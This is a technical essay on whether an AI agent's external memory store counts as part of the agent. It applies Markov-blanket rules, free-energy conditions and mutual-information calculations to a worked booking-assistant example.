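# Markov blankets and causal agent discovery as tests of whether a memory store belongs to an AI agent

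## Language models with memory stores, and what a boundary test must do

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Most products run a frozen model, whose weights do not change while it is in use. To carry information from one conversation to the next, developers attach a memory store, a database outside the weights that holds text between calls. Software retrieves passages from the store and writes notes to it. The whole system is usually called an agent, a general word for anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them.

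The name does not specify whether the agent includes its memory store. Suppose a user told a booking assistant last month that she prefers aisle seats, and the assistant saved a note saying so. Today she asks for a flight to Lisbon, and the frozen model receives the note along with her request and books an aisle seat. The store-inside boundary counts the store, including this note, as part of the agent, as a memory is part of a person. The store-outside boundary counts it as part of the environment, like a timetable the agent looks up. The choice affects how one describes ordinary events. If the user corrects the note, she has altered the agent under the store-inside boundary, but only something the agent reads under the store-outside boundary.

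Two formal methods might determine by calculation whether the note belongs to the agent, but their answers may depend on choices the modeler made before the test began. One method searches for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. The other, causal agent discovery, looks for the parts of a system that would behave differently if their behavior had different consequences.

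### One pass through the store

A frozen model keeps nothing between calls, so any continuity has to come in through the prompt, which is the text the model receives on each call. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe such models as stateless generators. For the booking assistant, one pass goes like this.

1. The user's message arrives.
2. Software searches the store. In the dominant design, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, it turns the message and the stored items into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and picks the few items nearest to the message.
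3. The software pastes those items into the prompt beside the message.
4. The model produces its output, and the software carries out the booking.
5. If the conversation contained something worth keeping, the software writes a new note, or merges it with an old one.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the cycle as formulas. Here $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the whole store at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task. Retrieval produces an excerpt $m_t = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, \mathcal{Q})$, and the agent takes the action $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$. The store then changes in two stages. A formation step $F$ extracts candidate notes from $\phi_t$, the output of the pass, and an evolution step $E$ merges them, resolves conflicts and discards what is of little use. The updated store is $\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = E(F(\mathcal{M}_t, \phi_t))$.

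The decision rule $\pi$ takes the excerpt $m_t$ as input, not the store $\mathcal{M}_t$ itself. A note that retrieval misses has no effect on that booking, and a note that retrieval finds reaches the model as text in a prompt, much as the user's own words do. The formulas also give the environment its own state $s_t$ and update rule, and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is separate from that state. So the notation describes exactly how information moves, but it doesn't settle whether the store is part of the agent.

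### Who can write to it

For the boundary question, the important difference between stores is who can change them. Some are read-only document collections, such as an airline's fare rules. Classical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses this kind of store, with the model drawing on documents that other people maintain. Other stores hold notes the model writes for itself, like the one about the aisle seat. Others are open to several models, or to people. Zhou and colleagues point out that these shared stores need read and write permissions and a way to resolve conflicts between stored facts. Any change to a store by someone or something other than the model is an outside edit.

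Real systems combine read-only stores with stores the agent can also write to. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sketches a retail assistant that can only read its product catalogue but can both read and write a record of each customer's purchases and conversations. A test might reasonably put the record inside the agent and the catalogue outside. The distinction between RAG and agent memory is also not firm. Hu and colleagues note that researchers in both areas have claimed the system HippoRAG as an example of their own subject.

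### What the surveys call it

Recent surveys mostly call the store external. Huang and colleagues define external memory as memory held outside the model's parameters or state. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as an "externalized repository" that links the model's frozen knowledge to a changing environment. Neither definition is based on a test. Huang and colleagues' definition depends only on where the text is stored, so every database is external, however tightly the software ties it to the model. "External" here is also relative to the model. Their survey defines an agent as a model plus, among other things, memory management, so a store could be external to the model and still belong to the agent.

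Hu and colleagues describe agent memory as an "external memory base" when contrasting it with changes to a model's internals, and as an "internal" one when contrasting it with the databases used in RAG. They also list modifying a shared memory buffer among the actions an agent takes on its environment. Each usage makes sense in its own comparison, but because the label depends on the comparison, it provides very little evidence about the boundary.

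Sumers and colleagues instead class reading from and writing to a long-term store as internal actions. Unlike the surveys just mentioned, they give a rule for hard cases, based on controllability and on how tightly components depend on each other. Live Wikipedia is external because other users may change it unexpectedly, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to may count as internal memory. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adapts the idea of controllability by defining the environment as whatever the agent cannot modify, so it counts a knowledge base as part of the environment.

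Both versions treat Wikipedia as external, but they classify a note differently if the assistant and the user can both edit it. The note is not part of the environment under the 2025 survey's rule, because the assistant can modify it. It is external under the rule that Sumers and colleagues apply to Wikipedia, because the user can also modify it, perhaps unexpectedly. The same difficulty arises with their retail assistant, whose catalogue counts as memory even though the assistant cannot write to it and the shop's staff presumably can.

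Zhou and colleagues call the boundary between agent and environment "a design choice with real performance consequences" and decline to make any stronger claim about what the agent is.

### The notebook argument

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) asks this question about a person and his notebook. Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions in the same way. If so, his belief lies partly outside his head, and Otto is best seen as a system that includes the notebook. They list four features that make this a clear case: Otto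 rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, he automatically endorses it on reading it, and he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, though they consider this last feature arguable. An assistant that searches its memory store on every message does well on the first feature, but a note inserted by an outside edit does badly on the last. Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto believes what is written in a notebook that has been tampered with, but they give no categorical answer. They allow that in intermediate cases the question may be indeterminate or may depend on the standards used.

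Someone still has to judge whether the notebook's role is similar enough to that of a memory. Even if it is, something can work as memory without being inside the agent, as a later experiment shows. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, some with the shortest path visible on the ground and some without. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path earned more total reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. The path substituted for internal capacity, which the researchers describe as the program externalizing its memory. But they had fixed the boundary in advance, at the observations coming in and the actions going out, and the path stayed outside it. Someone who draws the boundary with the store outside can therefore accept everything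 Clark and Chalmers say about what a notebook does for its owner and still place the notebook outside the agent.

### The tools

The formal tests replace that judgment about roles with calculations on a model of the system. They require only a few ideas from probability and causal reasoning, which the booking assistant will illustrate.

A **directed causal graph** is a drawing in which each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when changing the former can directly change the latter. If the user's seat preference shaped the note and the note shapes the booking, the graph is

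preference → note → booking.

An arrow points from a **parent** variable to its **child**, so here the note is a child of the preference and a parent of the booking.

Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are **conditionally independent** given a third, $Z$, when someone who already knows $Z$ learns nothing about $Y$ by finding out $X$. In symbols, $P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$. In the graph above, preference and booking are conditionally independent given the note. Among users whose note reads "aisle", those who no longer like aisle seats are booked into them as often as those who still do.

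**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose half the notes read "aisle" and half "window". If the assistant always books the seat in the note, the mutual information between note and booking is 1 bit. If it does so nine times in ten, whichever seat the note names, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the assistant ignores the notes and nothing else links them to its bookings, it is zero. Conditional mutual information is the same measure when a third variable is already known, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent given the third.

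Martin and colleagues use mutual information to formalize how a mark in the world can reduce the need for memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who finds a page corner folded knows that it was once flat. They then prove that if a history $H$ contains an artifact, there is a history $H'$ with one fewer observation that is equally informative about the next observation, $O_{t+1}$. That is, $I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H')$.

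None of these measures can distinguish a note that causes the booking from one that is only correlated with it. Suppose every user types her seat preference into every request, and the model follows the request and ignores the note. Aisle notes will still accompany aisle bookings every time, and if the two seats are equally popular, the mutual information will still be one bit. Testing whether the note affects the booking requires an **intervention**, which means setting a variable by hand regardless of what would normally determine it. Here that means changing "aisle" to "window" in the database, leaving everything else alone, and seeing what the assistant books. We write the probability of a booking after this change as $P(\text{booking} \mid do(\text{note} = \text{window}))$. It generally differs from $P(\text{booking} \mid \text{note} = \text{window})$, which describes users whose notes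 already read "window". In the graph, an intervention on the note removes the arrows that point into it.

Not every outside edit is an intervention in this sense. An engineer who picks a note's new text by tossing a coin intervenes on the note. But if a user corrects the note because her tastes have changed, her preference still determines the text, so her edit is not an intervention. That preference may also affect her next request.

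### The standard

A boundary test takes a description of the system and a candidate boundary and returns a pass or a fail. It gives a determinate verdict on the booking assistant when exactly one of the two candidates passes, and that candidate still passes when a modeler describes the same system in another reasonable way. The second condition is needed because every test depends on a frame, the modeler's choice of which variables to include and at what level of detail. For example, modelers can treat the store and the retrieved excerpt as one variable or two, and can count time in calls to the model or in whole conversations. A redescription is reasonable if it makes the same predictions as the original about what the assistant will book, both when nobody interferes and after an intervention on the note.

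A test can fall short of this by accepting both boundaries or by rejecting both. Suppose a crude test requires only that the candidate agent receive requests and make bookings that depend on them. The model alone passes, and so does the model together with its store. One could break the tie with a further rule, such as counting a store as memory only if access to it is fast enough, but then that rule, rather than the test, would decide whether the store belongs to the agent. A test can also be so strict that both candidates fail. If nothing may reach the agent except the user's requests, the store-outside boundary fails because retrieved notes also reach the model, and the store-inside boundary fails as soon as the user can correct a note on a settings page.

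The remaining failure is harder to spot because the test gives a clean result. Suppose the test places a note inside the agent if the agent wrote it, and a separate program writes the notes by summarizing each conversation after it ends. The test will find that the agent wrote the note if a modeler draws the model and the summarizer as one box, but not if the modeler draws two boxes and calls only the model the agent. The software is the same either way, and modelers who drew it differently would still agree about every booking.

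## Drawing the system and testing the Markov blanket of its graph

The first test uses the Markov blanket of a causal graph. A modeler describes the booking assistant with only a list of variables and the arrows between them, and can then find the blanket by hand, without collecting data or knowing any probabilities.

### The booking assistant as a graph

The assistant has one user, who prefers either window or aisle seats. They interact over $T$ turns, each consisting of one message and one answer. The subscript $t$ is the turn number.

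| Variable | What it stands for | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the user's seat preference | none |
| $Q_t$ | her message | $W$ |
| $R_t$ | the text that the software retrieves from the store | $Q_t$, $M_t$ |
| $H_t$ | the model's computation | $Q_t$, $R_t$ |
| $A_t$ | the answer, including any booking | $H_t$ |
| $N_t$ | the note that the model writes, which may be blank | $H_t$ |
| $E_k$ | one outside edit | none |
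| $M_{t+1}$ | the store's content when the next turn begins | $M_t$, $N_t$, any edits since turn $t$ began |

(Some of these letters also appear in the formulas of Hu and colleagues, with different meanings.)

When the user asks for a flight to Lisbon, $Q_t$ is her request, $R_t$ is the note about aisle seats, and $A_t$ is the booking. If nothing in the exchange is worth saving, $N_t$ is blank, and the store's content passes unchanged to the next turn unless someone edits it. The arrow from $M_t$ to $M_{t+1}$ represents what Zhou and colleagues call persistent state, as opposed to the ephemeral prompt. The graph omits the model's weights because they never change, and a constant carries no information about anything else.

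The store needs a separate variable for each turn. With a single variable, the arrows would form a loop from the store to the retrieved text, then to the computation, the note and back to the store. The usual rule for finding a blanket works reliably only on graphs without loops. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) explain in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* that influence travelling around loops can link the variables that the blanket should separate. With one variable per turn, every arrow points forward in time, so there is no loop.

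Engineers can choose which variables to include in the graph, but they have little choice about the directions of the arrows. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, noted that the shape of such a graph can be extremely sensitive to the order in which the modeler takes the variables, but that people mostly agree on an order because they follow the direction of causation. The assistant's software runs its steps in a known order, so two engineers who choose the same variables should draw the same arrows.

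A more realistic graph would have two more arrows, because the user's next message probably depends on the last answer and her edits probably depend on her preference. Adding both would not change the blankets worked out below for the two candidate boundaries.

### Pearl's rule

Pearl's 1986 paper gives a rule for finding a variable's blanket, which he calls its "screening neighborhood". Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, state the same rule under the name Markov blanket. The blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For a set of variables $B$, the blanket is everything outside $B$ that stands in one of these relations to a member of $B$:

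$$\mathrm{mb}(B) = \big(\mathrm{Pa}(B) \cup \mathrm{Ch}(B) \cup \mathrm{Pa}(\mathrm{Ch}(B))\big) \setminus B.$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}$ stands for parents and $\mathrm{Ch}$ for children, and the final term removes any variables that are in $B$ already.

An example from Pearl's paper shows why the blanket needs the children's other parents as well as the parents and children. A detector goes off if any of several coins lands heads. Suppose there are two coins. Before anyone looks at the detector, the first coin gives no information about the second. But if the detector has gone off and the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads. Learning a shared effect makes its causes dependent. Anyone who knows the blanket knows these shared effects, because they are the children, so the blanket must also contain their other causes.

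The full criterion behind the rule, called d-separation, applies to every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A known variable on a path usually blocks it. But where two arrows on the path meet head to head, as at the detector, the path is blocked until someone learns the value of that variable or of something downstream from it. Two sets of variables are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked.

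The rule is still in everyday use. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring causal graphs from data, describes the Markov blanket as central to several of these methods.

Cohen and Parmentier (2019), in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, define the blanket of a set as the smallest set that gives the required independence for every probability distribution that fits the graph. A smaller set may be enough for a particular distribution, and Pearl and colleagues also point out that these blankets are not always minimal. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) states that the rule gives the unique minimal blanket under faithfulness, which the paper assumes. Faithfulness means that the system has no independences except those its graph implies.

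### Applying the rule to both boundaries

The blankets and counts that follow are calculations for this example, not published results.

If the boundary puts the store outside the agent, the inside is the model's computation in every turn, $H_1$ to $H_T$. The parents of each computation are the message $Q_t$ and the retrieved text $R_t$, and its children are the answer $A_t$ and the note $N_t$. Neither child has another parent, so the blanket is every message, retrieved text, answer and note, or $4T$ variables. Someone who knows all of these would learn nothing more about the model's computation from the store's content, the edits or the user's preference.

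Under the store-inside boundary, the inside also includes the retrieved texts, the notes and the store's content at every turn. The messages are still parents of something inside, and so are the outside edits, because they change the store. The answers are the only children outside the boundary, and they have no other parents. The blanket therefore consists of every message, answer and outside edit, or $2T + K$ variables if there are $K$ edits. The user's preference is not in the blanket because it reaches the assistant only through her messages.

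So both boundaries pass. They could hardly have failed, because Cohen and Parmentier prove that every set of variables in such a graph has exactly one blanket. The answer in turn 3 and the message in turn 7 also pass as a pair, though nobody would call that pair an agent. Its blanket consists of the user's preference, the computation in turn 3, and the store content, retrieved text and computation in turn 7.

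Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make the same point in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with a network of 20 variables. They label one variable as internal and find its blanket, then label a neighboring variable instead and get a different blanket. A modeler can identify the blanket only after choosing which variables are inside. Bruineberg and colleagues also dispute, as a separate matter, whether a property of a graph can be read as a physical boundary at all. For the booking assistant, the modeler chose the inside twice and got a valid blanket each time. Both choices stayed fixed for all $T$ turns, though a boundary could in principle move while the system runs.

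### Choosing the smaller interface

An obvious way to break the tie is to prefer the boundary with the smaller blanket. We tend to think of an agent as fairly self-contained, with many interactions inside it and few across its edge, so if the blanket is the agent's interface with everything else, a smaller one seems more natural.

Over ten turns, the store-outside blanket has 40 variables. With three outside edits, the store-inside blanket has 23, so the store belongs to the agent. If there are 25 outside edits, perhaps because a calendar app also writes to the store, the store-inside blanket has 45, so the store belongs to the environment. In general, the store-inside blanket is smaller when there are fewer than two outside edits per turn.

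A store that outsiders keep rewriting does seem less like the agent's own memory, and Sumers and colleagues similarly treat live Wikipedia as external because other people may change it. But their rule depends on whether others can change the store at all, while the tie-breaker depends on how many variables the modeler uses to represent the changes.

Suppose another modeler draws one variable for all the edits between consecutive turns, instead of one per edit. The 25 edits then fit in at most ten variables, so the store-inside blanket has at most 30 variables, and the store is back inside the agent. Both modelers record the same edits and make the same predictions about every booking. The tie-breaker therefore doesn't give a determinate verdict, because a determinate verdict would stay the same under any reasonable redescription of the system. Counting variables is also a crude way to measure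 an interface, since a one-word correction to a note counts as much as a long message.

The count can also change because of a setting unrelated to the store. If the operator sets the model to always produce the same output for the same prompt, the messages and retrieved texts determine everything that happens in the model. These 20 variables are then enough to make the model independent of the rest, without the answers and notes. Pearl and colleagues handle such cases with a stricter version of d-separation, which accounts for variables that others determine completely.

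If retrieval and storage are also deterministic and the store starts out empty, the messages and edits together determine everything in the system. These $10 + K$ variables are therefore enough for either boundary. The store-outside boundary can also use the 20 messages and retrieved texts when that is fewer, so it never needs more variables than the store-inside boundary, which must use the messages and edits. With three edits, both boundaries need 13 variables. With 25 edits, the store-outside boundary needs 20 and the store-inside boundary needs 35.

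Pearl's rule, applied to the graph, still gives the old counts. The two methods disagree because a deterministic system is not faithful to its graph, meaning that it has independences the arrows don't imply. Anyone using the smaller interface as a test must therefore decide whether to find the blanket from the graph or from the probabilities. For the assistant with three edits, the graph method places the store inside, while the probability method leaves the question open.

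### Merging the message and the retrieved text

The graph has separate variables for the user's message and the retrieved text, but the model receives both in a single prompt. A modeler could reasonably draw them as one variable, $P_t$. The user's preference and the store's content would be parents of $P_t$, and $P_t$ would be the only parent of the model's computation. The rest of the graph would stay the same, and the new graph would make the same predictions about bookings, including bookings after an intervention on the note.

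| Drawing | Store-outside blanket | Store-inside blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Message and retrieved text separate | messages, retrieved texts, answers, notes: $4T$ | messages, answers, edits: $2T + K$ |
| Merged into one prompt | prompts, answers, notes: $3T$ | prompts, answers, edits, the user's preference: $2T + K + 1$ |

The store-outside blanket gets smaller but otherwise changes little. The store-inside blanket, however, now includes $W$, the user's preference for a window or aisle seat, so treating the blanket as the assistant's interface would make that preference part of the interface.

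This happens because the prompt is now a child of the store, which is inside the boundary. The user's preference is another parent of the prompt, so the rule adds it to the blanket. In the original graph, the preference and the store had no child in common, since the preference affected the message and the store affected the retrieved text. If the boundary leaves the store outside, merging the message and the retrieved text into one prompt doesn't add the preference to the blanket, because the prompt is only a parent of what is inside. The store and the preference may become dependent once someone knows the prompt, but both are outside, and a blanket doesn't need to separate outside variables from each other.

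Counting the prompt as part of the agent doesn't help either. The preference is then a parent of a node inside the agent, which puts it in the blanket for a different reason.

Bruineberg and colleagues find the same difficulty in a graph of the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain both act on neurons in the spine. If the command is treated as the inside, the hammer is part of its blanket because both are parents of the spinal neurons. They take this as evidence that the blanket need not match the boundary between an agent and its environment. In the booking assistant, however, the preference entered the blanket only when a modeler redrew the graph.

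Whether the preference is needed depends on how the software builds the prompt. Suppose half of all users prefer aisle seats and always type "aisle" in their first message, while the others never type it. Half of the stores already contain an aisle note, regardless of the user's preference, and retrieval always finds it. The software then blends the message and the note into a short summary, in which "aisle" appears once if it was in either of them. Three quarters of the summaries will contain the word, and two thirds of the users with those summaries will prefer the aisle. If we then learn that one of these users has no aisle note in her store, we can be certain that she prefers the aisle. If her store does have one, the probability falls to one half. As with the coin detector, knowing the prompt makes the store informative about the preference.

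But if the software puts each text under its own heading, the dependence disappears. The part of the prompt that holds the user's message already shows what she typed, so the store adds nothing. This labeled version corresponds to the usual way of merging variables in a causal graph. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (Tabell, Nykänen and colleagues, 2026) defines the merged variable as a vector that keeps the original variables as its components. Pearl's rule still places the preference in the graph's blanket, although the probabilities make it unnecessary, because the merged graph no longer records which component each parent affects.

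The merger also affects which boundary has the lower count. With ten turns, the store-inside boundary previously had the lower count whenever there were fewer than 20 edits, and now it does only when there are fewer than nine. With 15 edits, its count was 35 against 40 for the other boundary, and is now 36 against 30.

One might object to merging the message and the retrieved text. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (Tikka, Helske and Karvanen, 2021) shows that careless merging can create paths that the original graph did not have, and it defines a safer kind of group, the transit cluster. One of its conditions is that all the merged variables with parents outside the group must have the same outside parents. The message and the retrieved text break this condition, since the user's preference affects the message and the store affects the retrieved text.

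However, Tabell and colleagues use a weaker condition called coherence, which the merger satisfies. Coherence requires a directed path through the group from each of its outside parents to each of its outside children. Here the preference reaches the computation through the message, and the store reaches it through the retrieved text. Coherence guarantees that the merger creates no loops and no new directed connections between variables outside the group. Under some further conditions, the modeler can also still estimate causal effects from data without intervening. But the merger can still give two variables a common child, which is enough to change a blanket. A modeler could therefore follow recent advice on merging and still move the user's preference into the assistant's interface.

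A similar choice can affect the boundary that places the store outside the agent. Suppose the model writes its own search terms partway through a turn and then reads the results. If the modeler gives the search terms their own variable, they join the blanket as a child of the model's computation, and the store stays out. If the modeler treats them as part of the computation, the retrieved text becomes a child of the computation. The store's content is that text's other parent, so it also enters the blanket, which makes the store part of the agent's boundary.

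### A checklist for drawing the graph

Anyone who draws a graph like this should write down their answers to four questions before looking for a blanket, because each answer can change the result.

1. How long is a turn? The booking assistant searches its store once per message, but other agents do so more often. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) considers an agent that can read and write a store at every step of its reasoning, and argues that a store as fast as this can become working memory instead of an external database. If each of the ten turns has five steps, each with its own search terms, retrieved text and note, the store-outside blanket grows from 40 variables to 170. The store-inside blanket stays at $20 + K$, so even with 25 edits the store-inside boundary wins easily. Making turns longer has its own problem. If one turn covers a whole conversation, and the model reads notes that it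 wrote earlier in that conversation, the graph has a loop again.

2. Who can write to the store? The modeler should list every person and program with access, and say whether the graph has a variable for each edit that happened or for each opportunity to make one. If a user can open a settings page after every turn, she has $T$ opportunities even if she never uses them. The list should also include programs that work on the assistant's behalf. Suppose a separate summarizer writes the notes after reading each message and answer. The store-outside blanket then has $3T$ variables, because the notes are no longer children of the model's computation. If the summarizer is inside the store-inside boundary, that blanket still has $2T + K$ variables, but if it is outside, its output in each turn joins the blanket and the total is $3T + K$. With ten turns and three edits, the store-inside boundary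 wins by 23 to 30 in the first case and loses by 33 to 30 in the second.

3. Does anything reset the store? If a user clears it, that is one more outside edit. If the software wipes it on a schedule, the arrow from the old content to the new has to go at each wipe. In the extreme case, the software restores the same starting content before every turn. Notes and edits then have no effect on later turns, and the modeler can leave out store contents that nothing ever reads. The store-inside blanket shrinks to the messages and answers, 20 variables against 40, however many edits there are. So the smaller-interface rule favors the store-inside boundary even for a store that carries nothing from one turn to the next and does not work as memory at all.

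4. Which variables does the graph merge? For every variable that combines several others, the modeler should record its components and what affected each of them before the merger. Some combinations are simply mistakes. Merging each message with its answer into a transcript seems natural, for example, but it creates a loop, because the model's computation comes after the message and before the answer. Arbitrary merging can also add directed connections that the original graph lacks, as *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) warns. Other combinations are legitimate and still change the count. If a modeler draws the user's preference and all her edits as a single variable called "the user", that variable has arrows to the messages and to the store. With ten turns, the store-inside blanket then has 21 variables, whether she made three edits or 25.

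## Testing the free-energy version of the blanket

Pearl's rule finds a blanket for any set of variables, so both boundaries passed. The free energy principle, a theory of self-organization that began in neuroscience, sets stricter conditions. Its proponents apply it to things that stay distinct from their surroundings while both keep changing, such as cells and brains. *Multiscale integration* claims that the Markov blanket provides "a principled account of what constitutes a system, and what does not". If that is right, we should be able to use the principle to tell whether the memory store belongs to the agent.

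The full theory also holds that whatever lies inside such a blanket behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside. Free energy is a quantity that this inference would reduce. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes that it is not a physical energy. A boundary test can check for the blanket without testing for the inference. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argues that this free-energy blanket is the same mathematical object as Pearl's, applied to systems that change over time.

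### Four groups of variables

The theory divides all the variables into external states $y$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $x$. The sensory and active states together form the blanket, $b$. For a brain, according to *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, sensory receptors and muscles separate the neural states from objects outside. For the booking assistant, the two boundaries give these groups:

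| Group | Store-outside boundary | Store-inside boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | the model's computation | the model's computation, retrieved text, notes, store content |
| Sensory | messages, retrieved text | messages, outside edits |
| Active | answers, notes | answers |
| External | the user's preference, store content, outside edits | the user's preference |

The blankets are still those that Pearl's rule gave for the original graph, but they now have to satisfy three conditions: no direct influence between inside and outside, a steady state, and independence of inside from outside given the blanket.

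### No direct influence

Internal and external states may affect each other only through the blanket. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, write this as a restriction on what each group's rate of change may depend on:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{bmatrix} y\\ s\\ a\\ x\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} f_y(y,s,a)\\ f_s(y,s,a)\\ f_a(s,a,x)\\ f_x(s,a,x)\end{bmatrix} + \text{noise}.$$

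The internal states $x$ do not appear in the first two lines, and the external states $y$ do not appear in the last two. The assistant runs in separate steps, so the matching condition for its internal states is

$$P(x_{i+1} \mid y_i, s_i, a_i, x_i) = P(x_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, x_i),$$

where $i$ counts steps of the software, several of which make up a turn. The other three groups have similar conditions.

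Both boundaries pass the test. If the store is outside, it affects the model only through the retrieved text, which is sensory. If the store is inside, the user's preference affects it only through her messages and edits, which are also sensory. The second result depends on the table above, which classes her edits as sensory. If a modeler classes them as external instead, an external variable changes the store directly, and the boundary with the store inside fails.

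Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that the inside can be correlated with the outside, even given the blanket, when neither directly influences the other. Their counterexample has four fluctuating numbers, one each for the internal, external, sensory and active groups. The internal and external numbers do not act on each other directly, but the distribution they derive implies a correlation of about 0.15 between the two, given the sensory and active numbers. In a second example, the internal and external numbers do act on each other directly but are independent given the blanket, because at that strength of influence (about −0.08) the contributions to their correlation cancel. Proponents had defined the blanket by the absence of direct influence in some papers and by conditional independence in others, so a modeler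 has to check both.

Some versions of the theory also restrict certain circulating flows between the groups. Biehl and colleagues show that when a system satisfies both one such restriction and the no-direct-influence condition, its states form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states can then affect internal states only through active ones. In the booking assistant, a message could affect the model only through the model's own answers, which is backwards. The calculations below leave this restriction out.

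### A steady state

The theory applies to systems whose overall pattern of behavior has settled down. Individual variables may go on changing, but the probability of finding the system in any given state must stay the same:

$$p_{i+1}(y,s,a,x) = p_i(y,s,a,x).$$

A store that only grows cannot meet this condition. If the software saves notes and never deletes any, the store might hold ten notes this week and a thousand next year. The probability that it holds exactly ten notes rises and later falls to zero, so the distribution never settles.

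The steady-state condition covers all four groups together, so a growing store violates it under both boundaries, and the theory then doesn't apply to the assistant. A modeler interested only in seats can avoid this problem by including the one note about seats and leaving out the others. That note has only a few possible values, so it may have a steady state, and the smaller model makes the same predictions about which seat the assistant books.

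A store of fixed size that deletes old notes to make room for new ones may also settle, provided the chances of saving and deleting each kind of note stay the same. But if the software wipes the store every Sunday, it won't settle, because the probability of finding it empty changes with the day of the week.

### The same-time test

The remaining condition is that internal and external states are independent given the blanket. In the usual version, which we can call the same-time test, all the variables take their values at one moment:

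$$p(x_i, y_i \mid b_i) = p(x_i \mid b_i)\,p(y_i \mid b_i).$$

If the conditional mutual information $I(x_i; y_i \mid b_i)$ is above zero, the boundary leaks, and the number of bits measures how much.

The figures below are calculations for the booking assistant, not published results. Half of all users prefer aisle seats and half prefer window seats. A user's first message states her preference correctly 90% of the time, perhaps because some people book for a spouse, and the software stores the stated preference exactly. Weeks later, she asks for a flight to Lisbon without mentioning seats, and the assistant has not answered yet.

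Under the store-inside boundary, the current blanket contains only her request for the flight, which gives no information about her preference. But the note does. The information that the note $M$ and the preference $W$ share, given the current message $Q_t$, is

$$I(M;W \mid Q_t) = 1 - h(0.1) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits},$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability $p$. The store-inside boundary fails.

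The boundary that puts the store outside the agent passes the test. Between calls, nothing in the frozen model varies, so it shares no information with anything. During a call, the model's computation depends on the prompt, which is in the blanket, and perhaps on some random sampling.

So exactly one boundary passes, as a determinate verdict requires. But passing shows very little, because any program that stores nothing between uses would also pass, including a currency converter. The result also depends on treating the weights as a constant, which leaves out everything the model learned about the world in training.

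The result also changes as the conversation continues. Suppose the assistant books the seat named in the note and tells the user which seat it booked. The answer is part of the current blanket and reveals the note, so the shared information drops to zero and the store-inside boundary passes. The boundary fails again when the user sends her next message, because the answer is no longer part of the current blanket. If the assistant follows the note only nine times in ten, 0.211 bits of shared information remain after the answer.

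The length of a time step matters too. If a modeler treats everything from the first message to the Lisbon request as one step, the first message is part of the current blanket. The note was copied from that message, so the leak is again zero. The software behaves the same way and the user has the same role in the model, but the store now counts as internal.

### Applying the test to a brain

The 0.531 bits cannot show that the store is external, because a boundary around a memory that nobody doubts is internal can also fail the same-time test. Suppose a traveler closes her eyes and remembers which seat her husband likes. Her brain holds information about him that nothing she currently sees or does reveals, so the boundary around her brain fails just as the store-inside boundary does.

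The more accurate the note is, the more a boundary that includes it fails the test. The note would share a full bit with the preference if the first message were always correct, whereas a message that was correct only half the time would make the note useless and let the boundary pass. Boundaries that leave the memory out do better on this test, wherever the memory is stored.

Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Markov Blankets*, all of them sympathetic to the free energy principle, take up this objection. If the retina is part of the blanket, they ask, why don't we forget everything when we close our eyes? Their answer is that the independence condition describes the steady state, which a system approaches only once it has forgotten its starting point:

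$$p(y,x,b) = \lim_{\tau\to\infty} p(y,x,b,\tau \mid b_0).$$

Here $b_0$ is an observed blanket state, such as a sound heard or a message received, and $\tau$ is the time since then. Until that observation's effects fade, internal and external states may depend on each other in ways the current blanket does not explain. Remembering is a temporary departure from the blanket condition, though it may last for years.

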